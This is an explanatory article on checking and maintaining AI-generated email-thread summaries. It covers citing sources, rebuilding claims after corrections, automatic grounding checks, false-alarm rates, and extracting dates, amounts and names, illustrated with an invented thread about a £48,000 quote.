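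**Counts** depend on a rule for what qualifies, as well as a search. The third entry in the table is true if Tom's "I accept the price of £52,000" counts as stating a price. The model can help decide which messages qualify, but ordinary code should do the counting. In *MemShift*, some facts were defined by rules such as "someone with at least *n* one-off meetings in the last *w* days". When these facts changed, each of four small models worked out at most 25% of the new values correctly, while exact computation got at least 91% right. A much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 91.8% when it could see every relevant record, but it had to read up to 44,357 tokens (words or word fragments) for a single fact.

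**Judgements of tone** are easy to confuse with calculations. Priya moved the closing date from 12 June to 10 June, so "Priya brought the closing date forward by two days" is arithmetic. But "Priya is in a hurry" is a guess about her reasons. She described the change as a correction, so she may have typed the wrong date on Monday. It is usually better to leave such a guess out. If it stays in, the summary should label both it and any claim built on it as guesses, or the guess will appear as fact in a task such as "Reply to Priya urgently".

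**Conclusions that no message states** can combine several of these problems. "Tom can't sign yet" depends on Lena's request and on no later message having cleared the clause, so it needs both a quotation of her request and a search for such a message.

Language models are also less reliable at documenting conclusions than quotations. In *GenProve* (2026), Wei, Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to answer questions and label each sentence's use of its source as quotation, compression or inference. The models did well on quotation but struggled with inference. The labels come from *TROVE* (2025), which also has an "Others" category for cases such as contradiction. Wei and colleagues dropped that category as rare and vague, but a mail program would need a label for contradiction, for example when a summary cites m3 for Lena's approval.

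### What breaks the chain

A summary of a summary can lose the original wording as well as the references. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summarising discards exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first.

The best evidence on repeated summaries comes from AI agents that work for hours and replace their history with a summary when it gets too long. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that agents lost more of the user's rules as these summaries accumulated. In real coding sessions, the summaries dropped instructions about what to leave alone far more often than descriptions of what to build. "Please do not sign" is closer to the first kind. In an email example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary drops the user's condition and reduces the task to deleting promotional and spam messages. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026)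 reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, warns users that "multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

The mail program can avoid this by writing the digest from the messages themselves. If that takes too long, it can copy word for word the claims in the thread summaries, with their records attached.

An assistant's memory causes a similar problem, because the assistant may store "Priya charges £52,000" as a fact about Priya and use it months later. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems after someone deleted or corrected a source, or changed a tool the agent relied on. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available for use. The tests used records of AI agents at work, not email.

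Deleting a message doesn't delete the claims built on it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows Copilot removing a fact from its saved memories at a user's request, then mentioning it again because it was still in the chat history. In another example, a user tells a model that they live in Paris. Even after the two messages containing this fact are removed, a reader could work out the city from the model's later replies.

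Ohrimenko therefore proposes deleting every reply for which the model had the deleted message in its input. This rule is very broad for an email summary, because the model had all five messages in its input and deleting any one of them would remove the whole summary. References on each claim allow a narrower deletion, but the deleted message may have influenced the wording of claims that don't cite it. The broad rule is safer if Lena wants to erase something confidential. If Tom is only tidying his mailbox, the program could keep the claims and mark the source as deleted.

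### Rebuilding after a correction

A correction is harder to handle than a deletion, because the old message is still there with the old figure in it. Suppose Tom hasn't signed, and on Tuesday 9 June Priya sends a sixth message (m6): "Another correction: the price is £50,000." The program has to decide that £50,000 is now the current price, and then deal with every claim that depends on the old one.

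| Claim | After m6 |
|---|---|
| The price is £52,000. | Replace with £50,000. |
| The price rose by £4,000. | Recalculate as £2,000. |
| Ask finance for another £4,000. | Change to £2,000, or reopen the task if Tom has finished it. |
| The quote is open until 10 June. | Keep. It comes from m4 too, but from different words. |
| Tom accepted £52,000. | Keep as history. It doesn't show that he accepts £50,000. |
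| Nobody has objected to the price. | Search again, with m6 included and the new price in the question. |

The following procedure adapts the one in *MEMOREPAIR*:

1. Find every statement of the old value, including repetitions. If the program struck out only m4, Tom's words in m5 would still seem to support £52,000.
2. Follow the links forward to everything built from those statements, in digests, tasks, reminders and the assistant's memory. Add any search or count whose range includes the new message.
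3. Hide all the affected claims, or mark them "being updated", before repairing any of them.
4. Rebuild them in order, so that the price comes before the increase and the increase before the task. Let code repeat the calculations and counts.
5. Check each new claim against its sources, and show it only if everything it rests on has passed. Leave the others hidden, with a link to the new message.
6. Keep the old values as history, and tell the reader what changed.

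The second step works only if the program recorded the links when it built the claims. If one link is missing, the repair can miss everything further down the chain. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, the repair missed 17.7% of the affected items; with 5% removed, it missed 61.8%.

Many items may also stay hidden after the fifth step. When a source was corrected, the system restored only 45.1% of the potentially repairable items in one set of tests and 33.1% in another. Email claims such as a price increase should be easier to rebuild than the stored procedures in those tests, but a program still needs something to show when it can't rebuild a claim.

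The fourth step matters because noticing a change helps little if the program then computes the wrong new value. In *MemShift*, when a person changed a definition, such as who counts as important, detecting the change improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points when a small model recalculated the result, but by 26.9 points with exact computation.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, compared ways of updating an assistant's memory in 100 invented cases, and their results support keeping old values. A method that overwrote old entries answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly. Their own method kept the old text and marked it as superseded, for historical use only or in need of checking, and it answered all of those questions correctly. Passing these marks along the chain made less difference. Without that step, errors rose from 3 to 11 in 300 questions, which could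 be chance. A mailbox with thousands of claims would be a harder test, because each case had only six stored memories and the model usually had access to the new information anyway.

The procedure can't undo what people have already done. If Tom asked finance for £4,000 on Monday, correcting the task on Tuesday won't withdraw his request. He needs a notice that reads "The increase is now £2,000. You asked finance for £4,000 yesterday", with a link to Priya's new message.

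## Checking automatically whether a message supports a claim

A quote check can't detect that Lena's words contradict the claim that she approved the quote. A **grounding check** is any test of whether the source messages support a claim. Most grounding checks look for **entailment**. A text entails a claim when anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. Tom's "I accept the price of £52,000" entails that he accepts the price, but not that he will sign.

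### The procedure

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Replace pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense alone.
3. Choose the evidence, which can be the cited message, several messages or the whole thread.
4. Score how well the evidence supports each claim, usually from 0 to 1.
5. Compare each score with a threshold, often 0.5. Claims that score higher count as supported.
6. Delete, rewrite or flag the other claims.

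An automatic check starts by splitting the summary into short statements, because a sentence can be partly right. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) divided biographies written by language models into statements with one piece of information each, then checked these against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 such statements on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported statements.

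*CREDENCE* (2026) illustrates the second step with a sentence about Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize. After the program splits the sentence, the second claim begins with "He", which the program replaces with "Albert Einstein". Email is harder, because "it" in "Tom accepted it" could mean the price or the contract. If the program guesses wrong, it checks a claim that the summary never made. A method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) puts such guesses in square brackets, so a later step can rely on them less.

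The main benefit of these two steps is knowing which claim failed. A warning about Lena's approval is far more useful to Tom than one that says something in the summary is wrong. The steps don't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small checking model, found that splitting sentences further barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and roughly doubled its cost.

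The table runs the faulty summary of Tom's thread through the procedure, with invented scores and a threshold of 0.5.

| Claim | Cited message | Score against that message | Score against the whole thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom approved the £48,000 quote. | m2 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Lena approved the £48,000 quote. | m3 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Priya's price is £48,000. | m1 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Sign by 12 June. | m1 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

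"Lena approved" fails the check against m3 because the request not to sign contradicts it, and the program should record that contradiction. Many entailment models can return three verdicts: the text entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. *MiniCheck* merges the last two into "unsupported" because contradictions were rare in its test data, but the program needs to distinguish them to decide what to do next. It should rewrite or flag a contradicted claim, since deleting the one about Lena would also hide her objection. It can safely delete a claim with no basis in any message, such as a guess about the contents of clause 7.

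A rewritten claim has to go through the check again, since the model can make a new mistake.

### The cited message or the whole thread

Checking a claim against the cited message alone is quick, and the reader can easily repeat it. But in the table, this check passes two false claims, the old price and Tom's approval. Tom's approval passes because the imaginary checker gives more weight to "Agreed" than to the condition after it.

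Using the whole thread fixes this only if the checker reads the messages together. *MiniCheck* counts a claim as supported if any single document supports it. If a mail program applied that rule to each of the five messages separately, a false claim would have five chances to pass, and m1 would still support £48,000 whatever Priya wrote later.

Min and colleagues assume that the source doesn't contradict itself, which is reasonable for Wikipedia but not for a thread in which Priya gives two prices. For such a thread, the checker needs all the messages in order, with their dates and senders, and an instruction that a correction replaces the earlier figure.

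Some true claims also need support from more than one message. "The price rose by £4,000" fails when checked against m1 or m4 alone, but passes if the program joins the two. *MiniCheck* states that its tests don't require a checker to combine evidence from several documents, so its results may not hold for claims like this one.

Longer evidence can also cause a checker to make mistakes. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an entailment model compared a whole document with a three-sentence summary and scored the summary 0.91, even though nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence. When the model compared the texts sentence by sentence, that sentence scored no higher than 0.04.

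A mail program could therefore check each claim twice, first against the cited messages and then against the whole thread, and accept only claims that pass both checks. The first check catches claims that the cited messages don't support, and the second catches claims that a later message has made out of date. Running both checks takes more computation and produces more false alarms, because each check wrongly rejects some claims.

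### Why an average can hide one serious error

The usual score for a whole summary is the share of supported claims, calculated in the same way as citation recall:

share supported = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of claims, and each s is 1 if the evidence supports that claim and 0 if it doesn't. In the table above, the share is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, when the claims are checked against the cited messages, and 0 ÷ 4, or 0%, when they are checked against the whole thread.

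This formula gives every claim the same weight. A summary with nine correct claims scores 90% whether its tenth is the false claim "Lena approved the quote" or the wrong day for a phone call. If the model adds ten true but trivial claims to the summary with the false approval, the score rises to 95%, although Tom is just as likely to sign.

Averaging the raw scores has the same weakness. The three sentences in Laban and colleagues' example scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04 when the model compared them separately. Their average is 0.67, well above 0.5, which hides the problem that the lowest score would have revealed.

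But a program that rejects a summary because of its lowest score will reject many good ones. If a checker wrongly flags 6% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, a summary with ten supported claims has a 46% chance of at least one false flag. A better compromise is to require every approval, price and deadline to pass, and to be more lenient about other claims.

The share of supported statements is more useful for comparing systems. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's statements, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from Perplexity, which searched the web. The automatic version of their check estimated such overall shares with an error of less than 2%. It could still misjudge more than 2% of individual statements, because statements it wrongly passed and statements it wrongly failed can cancel out in an average. The share also doesn't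 account for anything the summary leaves out.

### Kinds of checker

**Entailment models** are usually small language models trained on pairs of texts. Laban and colleagues used one to score how well each sentence of the document supported each sentence of the summary. They kept the highest score for each summary sentence and averaged these scores.

*MiniCheck* was an attempt to make such models better at combining facts. GPT-4 wrote documents in which two sentences together supported a claim but neither did alone, then wrote versions with one of those sentences missing. Training on both versions taught the small model to detect when half of the evidence was missing. A summary that drops a condition, like the one after Tom's "Agreed", presents a similar problem.

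**Question-and-answer methods** turn the summary into questions, answer each one from the summary and again from the source, and compare the answers. For "Who approved the quote?", the answer from the faulty summary is "Tom and Lena", while the answer from the thread is at most Tom, with a condition. The two answers show the reader what is wrong. But the method can fail at any of its three steps, for instance if the program generates no question about Lena. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, one such method, QAFactEval, was less accurate than the best MiniCheck model and cost nearly eight times as much to run.

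**A language model as judge** is a general-purpose model instructed to check the summary. The judge in *HalluScan* (2026) splits an answer into claims, checks whether each one is supported, and reports the share that are. Its instructions allow it to use general knowledge as well as the source. That would be a mistake for email, because the judge might accept a plausible guess about clause 7 that no message supports.

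*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) lists two further approaches. One generates several answers and checks whether they agree, which multiplies the computation needed. The other examines the model's internal calculations, which a developer can see when running the model on their own machine but not when using it over the internet. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used the internal signals of small models to detect errors in summaries by much larger ones, without calling an outside service. That could suit a company that doesn't want to send its mail elsewhere.

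### How accurate the checkers are

Researchers often report **balanced accuracy**, the average of the percentage of unsupported texts the checker catches and the percentage of supported texts it passes. Random guessing scores 50%, and so does passing everything. The best version of *SummaC* reached 74.4% on summaries by older systems.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported much worse results. It used summaries by ten language models, with errors marked by people, but only for articles where popular checkers had often disagreed about the summaries. The best checker, GPT-4-Turbo, reached 57.65%, and most were close to 50%. These figures are for hard cases from 2024 and would be far too pessimistic for ordinary summaries.

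Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) reused the same benchmark in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Their best ordinary judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 68.8%. Part of the improvement comes from an easier test, because they left out summaries whose errors were debatable or harmless. GPT-4o's score rose from 56.3% to 62.5% between the two papers, with almost the same instructions.

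o3-mini reached 84% when it was also given nine other summaries of the same article, on which people had already marked the errors. A mail program can't do this for a private thread, since nobody has marked errors in other summaries of Tom's messages.

The clearest sign of progress comes from *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested old and new checkers on the same 12 datasets. It reports macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights supported and unsupported claims equally, so its scores aren't comparable with the figures above.

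| Checker | Average over 12 datasets | Summaries of meetings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 79.8 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 87.2 |

FaithLens is the researchers' own model and is small enough to run cheaply. It also explains each verdict, so a mail program could show Tom a reason along with the warning. GPT-5.2 scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, and stronger models now exist. The meetings column is probably the closest to email, because meetings also involve several people responding to each other. GPT-5.2 scores much lower there than its average, so a developer shouldn't choose a checker for email by its overall score.

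Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, tested two inexpensive models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on two older collections of news summaries. The models agreed with the human labels 86% to 89% of the time, with little or no reasoning before they answered. This result is less impressive for the larger collection, because only 18.4% of its summaries contained errors, so a checker that approved every summary would have scored almost 82%.

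The human labels may be wrong. When both models disagreed with a label, two people reviewed it and agreed with the models in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other. They had read the models' explanations first, which may have swayed them.

### Errors that the writer and the checker share

A checker is least useful when it misreads a message the same way as the model that wrote the summary. If a model takes Tom's "Agreed" as final when it summarises the thread, it may well make the same mistake when asked whether m2 supports the claim.

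Using a different model helps, but both models can make the same mistake. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from different companies, but Atasoy and colleagues found that they agreed with each other over 91% of the time, more often than either agreed with the human labels. The re-examined cases included 84 in which both models contradicted the label. The reviewers decided that both models were wrong in 14 of these, so comparing the models' answers would not have caught those errors.

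Adding more judges didn't solve the problem either. Tamber and colleagues combined the votes of four models on FaithBench, with the human-marked examples, and scored 80.2%, compared with 84% for o3-mini alone. Voting did help on some other tests.

Shared errors can also distort research on better summarisers. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o mark errors in summaries of news and chats, then trained models to avoid them. In one chat, Robert asks Pam to text him a shop's address, but in a summary he provides it. One of the study's three measures of the results also used GPT-4o. If GPT-4o misses a kind of error, the training doesn't discourage it and that measure doesn't count it. The other two measures don't use GPT-4o, which makes the results more credible.

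A mail program can reduce the problem by giving the checker only the claim and the messages, not the rest of the summary or the first model's reasoning. Ordinary code can do some of the comparison for prices and dates, and it won't repeat a language model's misreadings.

### Meaning that a message only implies

People leave a lot unsaid in email. If Tom writes "I am waiting for Lena", most of his colleagues would find it obvious that he won't sign until she replies. His message doesn't strictly entail that, so a strict checker would flag the claim.

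*MiniCheck* gives an example from an interview about what airlines can control. One speaker mentions airlines that blame the weather and labour problems. The other replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." A summary reports that experts disagree with the airlines about both. A checker has to recognise that "Weather, I understand" concedes the point about weather to detect the error.

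For their score, Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a statement, and they chose biographies partly because these suit that assumption. Email often doesn't, and even specialists disagree about difficult summaries. About half of the people who marked errors for *FaithBench* had published research on the subject, yet in the first round the annotators' agreement was sometimes no better than chance. It improved considerably after they discussed their differences.

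Some meanings depend on knowledge that isn't in the thread. If Priya writes "the usual terms", Tom may know that this means payment within 30 days, but the checker can't confirm it. Such cases need a verdict between "supported" and "unsupported". The checker could keep the claim "Tom won't sign until Lena replies" but label it as inferred and show Tom's sentence beside it.

### Why most warnings can be false

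Suppose a mail program checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. In this invented example, the checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 6% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 87%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported claims | 57 | 893 | 950 |
| Total | 97 | 903 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 97 flags, or about 41%, are correct. Supported claims outnumber unsupported ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the supported claims produces more flags than correctly flagging a large share of the unsupported ones.

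As the summariser improves, each flag is less likely to be right. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same checker would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 59 others, so only 12% of its flags would be right.

Real checkers may do worse than the invented one. With the human-marked examples, o3-mini caught 322 of 396 clearly faulty summaries (81%) in *FaithBench* but also flagged 27 of 203 good ones (13%). At those rates, about a quarter of the flags in the first example would be right. However, the *FaithBench* summaries were unusually difficult, and o3-mini judged whole summaries instead of single claims.

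A stricter threshold would catch more unsupported claims but also wrongly flag more supported ones. *MiniCheck* reports that most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1, so adjusting the threshold may make little difference in practice.

### Using an imperfect checker as a filter

Even with these false alarms, the checker in the example is useful. A person who reviews only the 97 flagged claims finds 40 of the 50 errors, while someone who reviews 97 randomly chosen claims can expect to find about five. About 1.1% of the claims that pass are unsupported, compared with 5% of all claims before the check.

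The program shouldn't delete flagged claims automatically, because it would remove 57 supported ones to get rid of 40 errors. Showing the relevant message beside each flagged claim is safer, because Tom can then dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds. But if he sees too many false alarms, he may start to ignore the flags.

A second, stronger checker can remove many of the false alarms before Tom sees them. Suppose it checks only the 97 flagged claims, confirms 90% of the true flags and clears 80% of the false ones. That leaves 36 true flags and about 11 false ones, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining flags are correct. The second checker can't recover the 10 errors that the first one missed, and it wrongly clears 4 more. The results will be worse if the two checkers tend to make the same mistakes.

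The main reason to use two stages is cost. Si and colleagues report that checking 1,200 examples cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and about $0.10 with FaithLens. If Tom receives 50 summaries a day with five claims each, and the costs per claim are similar, GPT-5.2 would cost about $3.20 a day and FaithLens about two cents. For a company with 10,000 employees who each receive that many, the daily cost would be about $32,000 with GPT-5.2 and $200 with FaithLens. If FaithLens checked every claim and flagged a tenth of them for GPT-5.2 to check, the company would pay about $3,400 a day.

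The number of comparisons also affects the cost. The biographies in *FActScore* were only 110 to 150 words long, but checking the 26 to 41 statements in each one against five passages takes 130 to 205 comparisons. Tom's four-claim summary needs 20 comparisons if the program checks each claim against each message separately. It needs only four if the program checks each claim against its cited messages, or four longer ones if it checks each claim against the whole thread.

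The program also needs a way to display the 903 claims that pass. A green tick beside each one would be right about 99% of the time, but 10 ticks would be beside unsupported claims. If one of those were "Lena approved the quote", the tick would give Tom another reason not to open her message. The program could instead leave passed claims unmarked.

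## Checking dates, amounts and names

Errors in dates, amounts and names tend to do more damage than errors in other details, because a bookkeeper can pay a sum straight from a summary, or a calendar app can store a date from one, without anyone reading the original sentence. But these errors are also easier to catch. Ordinary code can check whether £48,000 equals £52,000 and will give the same answer every time, whereas deciding whether "I am waiting for Lena" means that Tom won't sign takes judgement.

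### Comparing values step by step

1. Extract each value from the summary and from the cited message into a named field, along with the words it came from.
2. Convert both values to one format.
3. Compare them.
4. Search the rest of the thread for other values of the same field.

The first step usually needs a language model. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) describes a method in which the developer gives each field a name, a data type and a description in plain English, and the model returns a record with the fields filled in. If a field is only called "deadline", the model may enter 12 June without distinguishing the last day of Priya's offer from a day by which Tom has to sign. A description such as "last day on which the quote is open" is much clearer. The data type helps less, because a record can have the right type of data in every field and still be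 wrong.

Suppose the summary gives the price as "£52k", while Priya wrote "£52,000". A text search for "£52k" finds nothing in her message. To compare the two, the program replaces "£" with the currency code GBP, multiplies 52 by 1,000 because of the "k", and removes the comma from Priya's figure. Both values become GBP 52000, so they match.

Some amounts are harder to convert. "£52k" could be £52,300 rounded, which is fine in a quick overview but not in a payment. "£52,000 plus VAT" comes to £62,400 at the UK's standard rate of 20%, so the record needs a field for tax. A dollar sign can mean US, Canadian or Australian dollars. If the meaning isn't clear from the messages, the program should leave the field unresolved and show the original words.

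The table applies the procedure to the price and date in the misleading summary of Tom's thread.

| Field | Summary | Cited message (m1) | Match? | Other values in the thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | GBP 48000 | GBP 48000 | Yes | GBP 52000 in m4 and m5 |
| Closing date | 2026-06-12 | 2026-06-12 | Yes | 2026-06-10 in m4 |

Both values match the message they came from, and only the fourth step reveals the problem. Code can also check that the weekday matches the date. If Priya had written "Thursday 12 June", either the day or the date would be wrong, and Tom would need to ask her which.

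### How accurately models extract values

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested models on 995 invented messages in the style of workplace email, such as requests for sick leave and reports of computer faults. GPT-4o scored 0.96 on a version of F1, a measure out of 1 that falls when a system returns wrong values or misses right ones. Yet the records it produced for 473 of the messages, or 48%, had at least one error, and nearly all of those records contained a wrong value. The score was still high because each record had about five to nine values and near misses earned partial credit. For someone about to make a payment, the 48% matters more than the F1 score.

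Forcing the model to follow the required format didn't help GPT-4o. The number of records with errors rose to 555.

These results may exaggerate the risk for dates and amounts. The test counted any difference from the original record as an error, even in free text such as fault descriptions, where different wording can be equally good. Tenckhoff and colleagues don't give separate figures for each type of field, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

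Tests on other documents suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the type of field. For contracts, *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) reports that one specialised model averaged an F1 of 0.975 on names and similar short identifiers. No model scored above 0.70 on a contract's total value or above 0.476 on its annual value. These values often have to be converted or added up, so a price that a supplier states outright, as Priya does, should be easier to get right.

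Dates can be hard to extract when there are several to choose from. On scanned cheques, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that the date was the hardest field for every commercial system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found almost every correct date (304), but it also returned 686 wrong ones, apparently because it listed anything on the cheque that looked like a date. An email thread has the same problem. Tom's five short messages contain two closing dates, plus a date in each header.

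### Dates that depend on when someone wrote them

Suppose Lena emails Tom on Thursday 4 June 2026: "I can look at clause 7 next Friday." She could mean 5 June or 12 June. Priya's quote expires on 10 June, so Tom has time to sign only if Lena means 5 June.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Schedulers stumble over what ‘next’ week means*, people in Scotland, Northern Ireland and much of the United States tend to use "next Friday" for the Friday of the following week, while people in southern England tend to mean the coming Friday. People from the same place can differ too.

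Lena probably means 12 June, because most people writing on a Thursday would call 5 June "tomorrow". *See you next Tuesday*, a student essay (Wohlin, 2019), found that "next" was least ambiguous when the nearest possible day was one day away, and most ambiguous when it was three or four days away. "Next Friday" would therefore be harder to interpret in an email written on a Monday or Tuesday. But Tom shouldn't assume the likelier date when the quote is about to close. The summary should read "Lena can look at clause 7 next Friday (5 or 12 June)", so that he knows to ask her.

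The program has to count from the day Lena sent the message. If Tom opens it on Monday 8 June and the program counts from that day, the candidate dates become 12 and 19 June, and the summary no longer includes 5 June. The same mistake can happen when Tom quotes Lena's sentence in a later reply and the program counts from the reply's date.

The meaning of "tomorrow" also depends on the sender's time zone. Suppose Lena writes "I'll call you tomorrow" in London at 11.30 pm on Thursday, meaning Friday. Tom is in Tokyo, where it is already Friday morning. If the program converts the sending time to Tokyo time before it works out "tomorrow", the summary will give the day of the call as Saturday. The Date header normally includes the sender's offset from universal time, so the program can use Lena's local date instead. If she gave a time for the call, the program can then convert it to Tokyo time.

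Rule-based software for reading dates has existed for years. Stanford NLP Group's *Stanford Temporal Tagger* describes a tool that converts "next wednesday at 3pm" into a date and time, using an assumed reference time. A tool that returns only one date hides any ambiguity in the phrase, so the mail program also needs a list of ambiguous phrases. *Chronos* (2026), a memory system for AI assistants, stores the earliest and latest times an event could have happened. That works well for "early next week", but storing two separate dates is better for "next Friday", because a range from 5 to 12 June would include six days that Lena can't have meant.

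When the program converts a relative time to a date, it should also keep the original phrase. A prompt in *Memory Type Varies* (2026) tells the model to replace every relative time with a date and never to keep the phrase in the time field. That makes searching by date easier, but if the conversion is wrong, the field no longer shows why.

Code should do the calendar arithmetic. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) tested this on invented medical notes with instructions such as "MRI brain in two weeks". In the paper's system, a small trained model found each procedure and its time phrase, and code calculated the date. The system scored an F1 of about 0.99 for getting both the procedure and the date right. Two language models that wrote the dates themselves scored between 0.51 and 0.57, although they nearly always named the right procedure.

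The test was a little unfair to the language models because it counted a month as 30 days. Two months after 4 June is 4 August, 61 days later, so a model that gave the correct calendar date would have lost the point. But many of the mistakes were much larger than a day. GPT-4o-mini once placed "in approximately two months" 304 days in the past. Both language models were small, and neither could use a calculator. Laufer and colleagues say that a calculator would remove most of the difference.

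A language model can also write the code itself. In *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models translate time phrases into short programs, which a computer ran to get the dates. A developer can inspect the steps in such a program, which a model doesn't show when it writes a date directly.

Some deadlines have no date to calculate. Lena asked her colleagues not to sign "until clause 7 is amended", and nobody knows when that will be. The program should store the condition and leave the date field empty.

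### When a later message replaces a value

The quotation for £48,000 in m1 is genuine but out of date. To detect this, the program needs a rule that when several messages set the same field of the same offer, the one sent last gives the current value.

In Tom's thread, the rule gives £52,000 as the price and 10 June as the closing date. The program can mark the summary's £48,000 as "replaced on 3 June".

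When messages give different values for a date or amount, the most recently sent value is the current one, even if an earlier message gave a later date or a larger amount. In an example from *Convomem Benchmark* (2025), a product launch moves from 15 March to 1 April and then to 20 March. A program that chose the latest launch date would wrongly give 1 April instead of 20 March.

Simply taking the price in the newest message would fail if any of the invented sixth messages below were added to Tom's thread, although it works for the existing five.

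| Sixth message | Newest figure | Price still on offer for the work | Why the simple rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom: "The quote was £48,000 on Monday, so we are now over budget." | £48,000 | £52,000 | Tom repeats an old value. |
| Priya: "I could also train your staff for £6,000." | £6,000 | £52,000 | This is a separate offer. |
| Tom: "Would you accept £50,000?" | £50,000 | £52,000 | Priya hasn't accepted Tom's proposal. |

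For the first case, the program can use a language model to check whether each message sets a value or only repeats one. It also has to ignore earlier messages quoted below a reply. For the second, it has to label each price with what it covers, such as "work" or "training". For the third, it has to record who can change the field. Tom can propose a new price, but it doesn't apply until Priya agrees, and a reply such as "Let me see what I can do" isn't agreement.

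Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2023) developed labels for much of this in *MAILEX* and had people apply them to 1,500 real email threads from the archives of Enron, the collapsed energy company. If someone asks to change a budget from 2K to 3K, the labels record the old and new values separately. Another label records whether a response is positive, negative or unsure. The best system they tested scored only 0.37 for extracting details such as these values, and GPT-3.5 scored below 0.06. Those models are long out of date, but a developer could still use the labels.

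Current models also have trouble with corrected values. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates workplaces in which people correct figures in chats, emails and reports while the old versions remain. Models answered each question from 10 records retrieved by a search. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model overall, correctly answered 67.5% of questions that required only a stated value, and 36.3% of those where records conflicted, for instance because someone had corrected a deadline. With 50 records per question, the figures were 77.6% and 55.2%.

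Part of the problem is that the search doesn't find the correction. A thread summariser has an advantage because the program can give the model every message in the thread, but it would still miss a correction that Priya made by phone or in an email with a new subject line.

When the program can't determine which value is current, it should show both with their dates and senders: "£52,000 (Priya, 3 June); £50,000 proposed by Tom, no reply yet". Otherwise, it should show the current value and update any claims that depend on the old one, such as the size of the price increase.

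### Due dates in Gmail reminders

If an email thread mentions a due date for something the user has to do, Google says the user can click "Remind me" in Gmail's AI Overview to set a reminder, then "Edit reminder" to change the date. On phones and tablets, the overview can show the task and deadline with the button, according to Google's *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview*. The reminder appears at the top of the inbox on the due date.

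If Gmail used Priya's first closing date, Tom would see the reminder on 12 June, two days after her quote had closed. He could correct the date beforehand only if he knew it was wrong. He would be more likely to notice the error if the reminder also showed Priya's words, "the closing date is Wednesday 10 June". In its instructions, Google doesn't mention showing the message's wording beside the date or updating the date automatically when a later message changes it.

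Editing the reminder is useful even when Gmail finds the right date. A reminder on 10 June would leave Tom only that day to get Lena's answer and sign, so he might move it to 8 June.

A calendar entry can be wrong even if the software created it without an error message. In tests of AI agents by Singh and colleagues, 99.7% of the best agent's calls to the email and calendar software succeeded, but the agent passed only 2 of the 12 tasks that involved changing the calendar.

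### Names and roles

Models are good at finding names in a document, but a name doesn't always identify a person. If the company has two people called Tom, "Tom approved the price" could refer to the buyer or to someone in accounts. The program should identify people by their email addresses and add a surname or department when two people in the thread share a name.

As with authors and times, code should copy email addresses from the headers. In an example from *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, corrupted email addresses while extracting them from a poor scan of a bankruptcy document. Email text is much cleaner, but having code copy the addresses removes the risk altogether.

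The name displayed beside an email is weak evidence of who sent it, because senders choose their own display names and anyone can use "Lena". The mail program can compare the address with the one Lena normally uses and warn the recipient if it is different. The warning will sometimes be a false alarm, for example when Lena writes from her personal account. Several people may also share an address, as often happens in accounts departments, so the address may identify only the department that sent the email.

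Roles need a separate check, because a summary can name the right people and still mix up who asked and who agreed. The program can extract fields such as "person asking", "person asked" and "person agreeing", then compare them with the sender of the cited message. If the claim is "Priya asked Tom not to sign" but Lena sent the cited message, the program can flag the mismatch, so Tom doesn't have to notice Lena's name beside the claim.

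A summary should attribute agreement directly to someone only if the cited message comes from them. If Tom writes "Lena is happy with clause 7", the summary should read "Tom says Lena is happy with clause 7".

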